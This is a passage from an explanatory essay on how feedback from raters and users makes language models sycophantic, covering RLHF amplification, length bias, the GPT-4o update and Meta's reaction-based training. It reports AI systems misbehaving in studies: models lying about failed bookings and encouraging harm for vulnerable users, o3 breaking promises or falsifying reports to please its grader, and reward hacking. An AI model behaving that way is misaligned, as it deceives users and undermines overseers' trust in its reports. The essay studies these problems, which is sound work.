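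These studies asked people for things they already knew about themselves, but a feedback rater has to work to form an opinion. The results therefore support the idea that the truth serum can reduce lying, but they provide little evidence about whether it can get a rater to do work such as checking a date.

The main practical evidence for occasional checks is a peer grading system that Wright and colleagues ran in a large class for three years. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, two of whom designed the system with others, report that it worked well.

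### Honest minorities

Liu and colleagues argue that contracts comparing one rater with another don't carry over from older labelling tasks to preference comparisons, because raters can legitimately prefer different answers. They therefore favour repeat checks. They also describe a 2024 method by Hao and Duan for dealing with raters who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. The method tries to learn over many rounds which rater is most accurate, but accuracy is hard to define when raters differ in taste.

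Honest raters with minority tastes can lose money under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair, and that answer is equally likely to appear first or second. With a $1 stake, two typical honest raters agree 58% of the time and earn an average of 8 cents each per comparison. An honest rater who always prefers the less popular answer agrees with a typical rater only 30% of the time and loses an average of 20 cents. A rater who ignores their own opinion and picks the answer most people prefer gains an average of 20 cents when paired with a typical rater, and if both raters do this, they earn an average of 50 cents each.

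Paying raters for agreement would also distort what the model learns. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer, and two-thirds of the rest switch to it because of the pay. The company would then record 90% support for that answer. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers would grow from 0.85 to 2.20, and training would push the model towards the popular answer much harder than raters' real preferences justify.

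Peer prediction and the truth serum partly answer the objection, since neither penalises an answer just for being unpopular. In the chatty example, raters who preferred the formal answer earned less on average than those who preferred the chatty one, but they would have earned less still by lying. This protection depends on raters having no clue to what their peers will say apart from their own preference. Miller and colleagues compare someone with such a clue to an employee who can guess the boss's opinion, and conclude that no scoring rule can fully separate what the employee thinks from what they expect the boss to think. An experienced rater who has learned which answers are popular is in a similar position.

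Miller and colleagues also suggest modelling differences in taste. A fan of action films and a fan of romantic comedies will predictably disagree, so a company with enough past ratings can allow for each person's tastes when it predicts what another rater will say. This would help people who belong to a recognisable group, but someone with unusual tastes, or with too few past ratings to reveal them, would still look like a careless rater.

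They also suggest asking about separate qualities, as a restaurant guide does with food, decor and service. A company comparing model answers could ask raters which one contains a factual error and, separately, which one they prefer. Two careful people should usually agree about the error, so a bonus for agreement does less harm there, though raters could still coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to spot. The company could pay a flat rate for the preference question, leaving raters free to disagree.

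## How raters' preferences become model habits

Training can exaggerate any preference that raters share, so raters who only slightly favour agreeable answers can produce a model that agrees with people most of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained working conditions might cause this preference, but training can exaggerate it whatever the cause.

### From 55% to 88%

If *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

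*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, calculating the gap in scores from the raters' choices. If a share *P* of raters chose answer A, the gap is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the agreeable answer are then ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

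If λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible result of training has a simple form:

*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)*

The odds of the agreeable answer therefore rise by a factor of e^(0.20/λ). With λ at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to give the agreeable answer half the time now gives it 88% of the time.

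| Penalty weight, λ | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model copies the raters' split. With a smaller weight, it exaggerates the split, because it would earn the most reward by always giving the higher-scoring answer, and only the penalty discourages that.

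The effect also depends on where the model starts. If it gave the agreeable answer only 2% of the time before training, the same factor of 7.4 would raise that to 13%. Training exaggerates good preferences as much as bad ones. If raters chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time, its share would fall from 50% to 12%.

Real training falls short of this calculation in several ways, because the calculation assumes that:

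- raters supply unlimited comparisons and the reward model fits them exactly;
- the language model can learn any mix of answers, and training continues until it reaches the best one;
- the two answers differ only in agreeableness;
- no later stage of training changes the result.

Some of these assumptions overstate the problem. A developer who stops training early will get less than 88%. But reward models also give some bad answers high scores, and hard training pushes the language model towards those answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton showing that too much training against an imperfect reward model makes answers worse by the standard the developer cares about.

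An experiment at Meta gives some idea of how fast a tilt grows. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they wrote one set of grading instructions that favoured the value and another that favoured its opposite. They then counted how often the trained models endorsed claims they should have challenged.

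After 10 training steps, the models trained to favour the values did so 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The difference grew throughout, as the theory predicts, but it was much smaller than the 38-point jump in the idealised example. It may also overstate the usual effect, because the researchers chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Twenty values picked at random moved the models in both directions.

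### When training makes agreement more common

A language model can answer a mistaken user in thousands of ways. Some answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake, and within each kind some are much better written than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes answers that agree more common.

Take all the answers that the starting model might give to a prompt containing a false belief, and divide them into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under the same idealised training as before, the share of agreeing answers goes up if and only if

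*average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/λ) over correcting answers*

Each average weights answers by how often the starting model gives them. When λ is large and training changes the model only a little, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards. When λ is small, the highest-scoring answers count far more than the rest.

Suppose every correction scores 1.0, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.9, and the remaining tenth, which are unusually persuasive, score 1.5. The agreeing answers average 0.96, less than the corrections. If the model starts out giving corrections and agreeing answers equally often and λ is 1, training reduces agreement slightly, to 49.5%. If λ is 0.1, agreement rises to 94%, and nearly all of it consists of the persuasive answers. A developer who checked average rewards, or checked the model early in training, would have expected agreement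 to fall.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average rewards back to the raters. The relevant comparisons are between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds across those comparisons.

That average can differ in sign from the overall vote. Imagine that raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine corrections out of ten, by 60% to 40%. The tenth correction exposes the mistake so clearly that 99% of raters choose it. The agreeing answer wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

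*0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09*

so corrections have the higher average reward. A few corrections that raters find overwhelming can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On the rest, training should reduce agreement with the mistake.

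They tested this by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Picking from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. This fits the theory but isn't very surprising, since reward scores determined both how the researchers sorted the prompts and which answers they kept. But they sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the reward's tilt towards or away from agreement on a given prompt seems to carry over from one model to another. A model also agreed with mistaken users more often after full RLHF than before it.

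Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop agreement rising above its starting level. In the 55% example, the right deduction is the original gap of 0.20. To apply this correction, the developer needs software that recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and must know that the user's belief is false. Shapira's team didn't train a model with the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement when selecting answers.

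### The first look at raters' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to measure how far raters favour agreement. They used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used those features to predict which answer the rater had chosen.

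The predictions were right on 71.3% of the comparisons that the researchers had set aside, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also tended to choose truthful answers. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

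This analysis can't show that raters reward flattery, because the feature covered true beliefs as well as false ones. When a user is right, raters should prefer an answer that agrees. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 common misconceptions. They generated thousands of answers endorsing each misconception and kept the most convincing, as scored by a reward model.

The researchers used the reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 to compare convincing falsehoods that agreed with a user's misconception against two kinds of correction. The falsehood beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% figure probably reflects a preference for explanation as much as for agreement.

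For each pair, five crowd workers compared the falsehood with the explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not expressed the misconception themselves, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. Their mistakes therefore seem to come less from a taste for flattery than from difficulty spotting errors, which askers on Google Answers also had.

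The effect on training was mixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a Claude model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user said they liked. It had shown some sycophancy before that stage, so raters' preferences can't have been the only cause.

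Later models resist at least one kind of pressure much better. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a supposed expert confidently endorsing a wrong option. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option 80% of the time and GPT-5 4% of the time, so training on human preferences doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy on GPT-4's scale. The comparison doesn't show what OpenAI changed, though, and a blunt false claim in an exam question is easier to resist than a user's hope that their novel is good.

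### Three datasets compared

Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the question in October 2026 and improved on earlier work by comparing three preference datasets and separating warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim.

The first dataset was HH-RLHF. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The third was Community Alignment, which Meta collected from people in five countries to study differences in values. An AI grader identified the claims users made, judged whether each was valid, and rated every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

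| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Net margin, in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Wins by the more agreeable answer, ignoring ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

Raters favoured agreement in all three datasets, but only barely in Community Alignment. The last row, calculated from the ones above it, shows that when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it equally often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The margins for these two datasets differ because HH-RLHF had fewer ties.

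The margins also depend on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the preference for agreement was much weaker in HH-RLHF but at its strongest in Chatbot Arena. A Chatbot Arena visitor who describes a quarrel and asks who was right may well vote for the answer that takes their side. But visitors didn't always prefer agreement. When they made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, the margin in favor of agreement was −3.5 points.

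Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. They point out that raters often preferred agreement where it was appropriate. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, by net margins of 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

A margin of only two points across all pairs doesn't prove that training on them is safe, because in at least 80% of pairs the grader flagged both answers or neither, and such pairs teach the reward model little about inappropriate agreement. When the grader flagged exactly one answer, raters preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are at least as large as the tilt that took the idealised model from 50% to 88%. However, they don't hold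 everything else equal, and the flagged answers may have won because they were clearer or more detailed.

The grader adds some uncertainty. When two other AI models graded the same answers, they also rated the preferred answers as more agreeable in every dataset, but one of them ranked Chatbot Arena above HH-RLHF. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors would usually make a real preference look smaller.

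The negative margin for Community Alignment, −2.3 points, is also uncertain because it is close to zero and the study required only a little over 100 comparisons to report a category. Among American raters alone, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on about 125 choices. Community Alignment's raters seem to have cared much less about agreement overall, but there is little evidence that they consistently punished flattery.

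### Instructions, raters and pay

The three datasets differ in almost everything that could affect a rater's choice.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Mostly US workers on Mechanical Turk | Visitors to a public website | 3,603 people in five countries |
| Pay | Mostly per task | None | $28 to $90 an hour |
| Answers to choose from | Two | Two | Four |
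| Who wrote the prompts | The rater | The visitor | Researchers and raters |
| Conversations with moral or personal claims | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |

The best-paid raters in the table had the smallest margin, but this doesn't establish that good hourly pay reduces flattery. The unpaid visitors and the workers paid per task chose the more agreeable answer equally often, which doesn't fit a simple relation with pay. Community Alignment's researchers also changed far more than the wage. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained every rater, tested raters' attention and had people check raters' written explanations of their choices. Any of these measures, or the pay, could have made raters more careful. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to assign it at random and give every rater the same answers and instructions.

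Anthropic told the HH-RLHF workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but it did not expect them to check many facts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. Telling raters to value honesty does little if they aren't given time or a reason to look for dishonesty.

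Community Alignment asked raters to discuss "something important to you or that represents your values", according to *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset of preferences from several countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this request made raters think about values, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena just pick the response they prefer. That is plausible, but nobody has tried both sets of instructions on the same people.

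Choosing raters could matter as much as instructing them. At an early stage of the HH-RLHF project, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, assuming good writers would also be good judges. It did not screen them by their choices, which later turned out to match its own researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. With so few people producing most of the data, one prolific rater's preference for reassurance could noticeably change the dataset.

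Which answers raters see also matters, because they can't reward a correction they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues found that four ordinary samples from a language model usually express much the same values. Only 15% of these sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, compared with 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values. Community Alignment used this method for three of the four opening answers in each conversation. The same limitation presumably applies to sycophancy. If both of a model's draft answers praise a bad business plan, the rater's choice can teach the model to praise the plan more skilfully but not to criticise it.

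Shapira and colleagues offer another explanation, based on who writes the prompt. A rater may like an answer because it supports the user or because it agrees with the rater's own beliefs. The second motive should be strongest when the rater is also the user. They therefore conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than people who judge replies to someone else's.

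The three datasets fit this conjecture loosely. HH-RLHF's workers and Chatbot Arena's visitors wrote their own messages, and those two datasets had the larger margins. In Community Alignment, raters opened some conversations with their own prompts and others with prompts the researchers had written. Comparing the opening turns of these two kinds of conversation would test the conjecture with the same raters, pay and method of generating answers. The topics would still differ, because raters were more likely to write about things they cared about. The best test would therefore also have a second rater judge the answers to the first rater's prompt.

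### Why models learned to write at length

Raters' choices also pushed models towards long answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in human preference data. A reward model trained on such data can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not the answers are helpful, and can also favour exclamation marks and bold text.

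Length also distorted comparisons between finished models. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) cites work by Dubois and others on this problem. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a language model judges the answers, now has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's.

On Google Answers, longer answers usually took more time to write, but a language model can add 500 words in almost no time. A rater may choose a model's longer answer because they mistake its length for effort, or because it is in fact more complete.

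Corrections for length have to separate these two reasons for choosing a longer answer. One method balances the training data so that the longer answer doesn't win too often. Another, which *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes, divides the reward into two parts:

*r = r_quality + ρ × length*

Here ρ is the reward for each extra unit of length. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer than another, and raters choose it 55% of the time. With ρ at 0.002 per word, length accounts for the whole reward gap of 0.20, and the two answers get the same quality score. The developer can then train the language model on quality alone. Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a length penalty while training the language model.

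If people preferred the longer answer because it was more complete, correcting for length discards a good reason for their choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data and separating out length both weakened the link between length and reward. Both methods also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

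By 2026, some reward models had overcorrected and penalized long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both averaged under 190 words) and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A reward model that ignored padding would prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

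The oldest of the five models, from 2023, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually scored a padded correct answer above the wrong one, apparently because it was longer. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and this had created a bias against them.

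Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They found the pattern of activity inside each reward model that distinguished long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. In the 2023 model, the correlation between length and reward on a general test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

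The researchers also had each reward model rank 64 answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what happens in training. The average correlation between length and reward was only 0.10 before the correction and 0.04 after it. In these public reward models, then, length bias is now a fairly small problem that developers know how to reduce. It may return as AI judges replace human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study of AI judges that graded answers against a checklist. About 90% of the marks were for including something, and longer answers earned more of those marks.

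Agreement with the user has proved much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The five models gave the wrong answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models did better than the 2023 one, but one of them still scored the wrong answer higher 58% of the time. When the researchers tried to subtract agreement with the method that had worked for length, the reward models also gave lower scores to agreement with users who were right. A developer can usually shorten an answer without making it false, but removing only the agreement with mistaken users requires a reward model that can detect when the user is mistaken.

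## Training models on users' satisfaction

Companies can also train a model on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer they like. These ratings cost nothing and come from the people who asked the questions, but the company has much less control over them than over paid comparisons.

Users choose whether to rate a chatbot's messages, and they rarely do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. Askers on Google Answers, by contrast, rated most of the answers they received. Hearts were most common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. To turn hearts into training data, the researchers labelled messages without one as negative examples. An answer that a user found correct and used, but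 didn't give a heart, therefore got the same label as a bad one.

Users also judge answers about themselves, so they may favour ones that take their side, as visitors to Chatbot Arena seem to have done. Like askers on Google Answers, users can rate an answer as soon as it arrives, before checking it. Someone whose chatbot falsely reports that it has booked a flight will be satisfied until they discover that they have no booking.

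The model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. A user's messages reveal their opinions and moods, so training can teach the model to answer different people differently.

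### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

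Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

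| Subject | What OpenAI stated as fact | What OpenAI thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | The combined changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Users' ratings | They sometimes favour agreeable answers | They amplified the shift |
| Memory | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | No broad effect claimed, for lack of evidence |

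Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered. The ratings plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not establish that they caused it.

Adding a reward based on users' thumbs ratings could tip a model from corrections towards agreeable answers. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeable answer, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 lower. The correction's total reward is then 0.06 higher if thumbs make up 30% of the total, but 0.06 lower if they make up 45%. Under the idealised training described earlier, with λ at 0.05 and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, the share of corrections would be 77% in the first case and 23% in the second.

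OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old model. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate flattering answers more highly, training on their thumbs ratings makes the model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts thumbs ratings then records an improvement.

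Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and offer some users an early trial.

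OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which could make sycophancy worse if it means giving the model more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Do people prefer advice that takes their side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. The second experiment also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had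 written the reply.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite. The instructions are given in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

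The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
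| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving adviser more. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval. Believing that an AI had written the reply lowered participants' opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

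The difference in quality ratings for real conflicts looks small, but training could exaggerate it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the margin of error implies that a random participant from the approving group would have rated the advice higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. That is more than the 55% that idealised training turned into 88%.

No group received balanced advice, so these results don't show that people prefer flattery to it. A model instructed to call someone's conduct morally unacceptable may simply be unpleasant to talk to. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some participants in the real conflicts may also have been right, so their greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of poor judgement, at least by the forum's standards.

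A satisfied user may not know that a chatbot has misled them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show that the guess is wrong.

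Of the people using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since 11.8% found the rule with a chatbot instructed to make them feel intelligent. The examples mattered more, because people treated sequences that fitted their guess as new evidence for it. More people dropped out of the random-number group before giving a final confidence rating, but probably not enough to explain the fivefold difference.

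### From simulated users to real ones

In 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues warned about training on users' ratings. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence by users who wanted approval for them.

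The model learned to do this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. It identified those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change, because their questions didn't resemble conversations with those users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. The first was to add safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

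The experiment showed that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Companies have since reported results from training on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues trained versions of a larger Llama model, varying the weight on a reward that predicted heart reactions, then tested them on Meta's users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
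|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

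The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. Training changed how the model treated everyone to gain those few reactions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where people may be especially open to flattery. The test counted hearts, so it can't show whether the model singled out vulnerable users as Williams's model did.

In a later Meta project, paid annotators supplied the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples.

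Relying on annotators did not prevent the model from exploiting its reward. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released this version, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign. This threshold helps catch a model that has learned to exploit one reward model, but not one that users enjoy because it flatters them, since the project's goal was engagement.

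### When the grader and the user want different things

Training can also make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

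An honest model and one that follows its grader behave alike when the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who wanted honesty and an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

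| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, whichever side the leaders were on. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. The researchers also ran 14 tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or leaders. When users and leaders disagreed with each other, training made little difference.

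The increase was clear on some coding tests but small or uncertain on others. The method may also be biased towards the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, they measured a slight preference for the grader on three of four tests. They think the model had not learned its role well. A constant bias would make any single result less reliable, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew during o3's training.

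A Google Answers Researcher who padded an answer to earn five stars was also working for the rating, but there the asker gave the stars. Pleasing the asker could mean leaving an error uncorrected, but not siding with a third party against them. In the o3 experiment, the grader was a separate automated process, so a model could get a high grade while going against both the user and the developer.

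The comparison also fails on motive. A Researcher wanted the tips and future customers that good ratings could bring, but the experiment doesn't show that the model wants a high score. It shows that a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The experiment also didn't involve thumbs-up ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about models trained on users' approval.

### Delayed ratings and ratings after checking

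One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that a chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the person more hopeful about the outcome, even if it doesn't improve the outcome. Its method simulates the consequences of an answer and shows them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The paper argues theoretically that hindsight generally reduces the problem, though in practice the benefit depends on how realistic the simulation is.

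Delaying the rating helps only if the consequences reveal the mistake. A traveller will find out that a flight was never booked, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and could still be pleased with the advice a year later.

The success of OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction depends on how it measures satisfaction. If OpenAI counts return visits, it may reward flattery again, because Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the approving adviser. Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week.

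Another option is to have users check an answer before they rate it. A booking assistant could show the airline's confirmation, or the error message, next to the rating buttons. Batista and Griffiths's results suggest that evidence from outside the conversation would help, since people did much better when the number sequences didn't depend on their guesses. But none of these experiments compared ratings before and after checking, so the effect on training is unknown. Users who check may also be unusual, which would make the ratings even less representative.

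### Expert review and tests before release

When experts review answers that users like, it matters how the company combines the two judgements. Han and colleagues trained their model for hearts, helpfulness and safety together, but used a different set of prompts for each, so the helpfulness reward didn't score the answers the model wrote to get hearts. They suggest, but had not yet tried, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which should stop the model from gaining reward by adding a needless goodbye.

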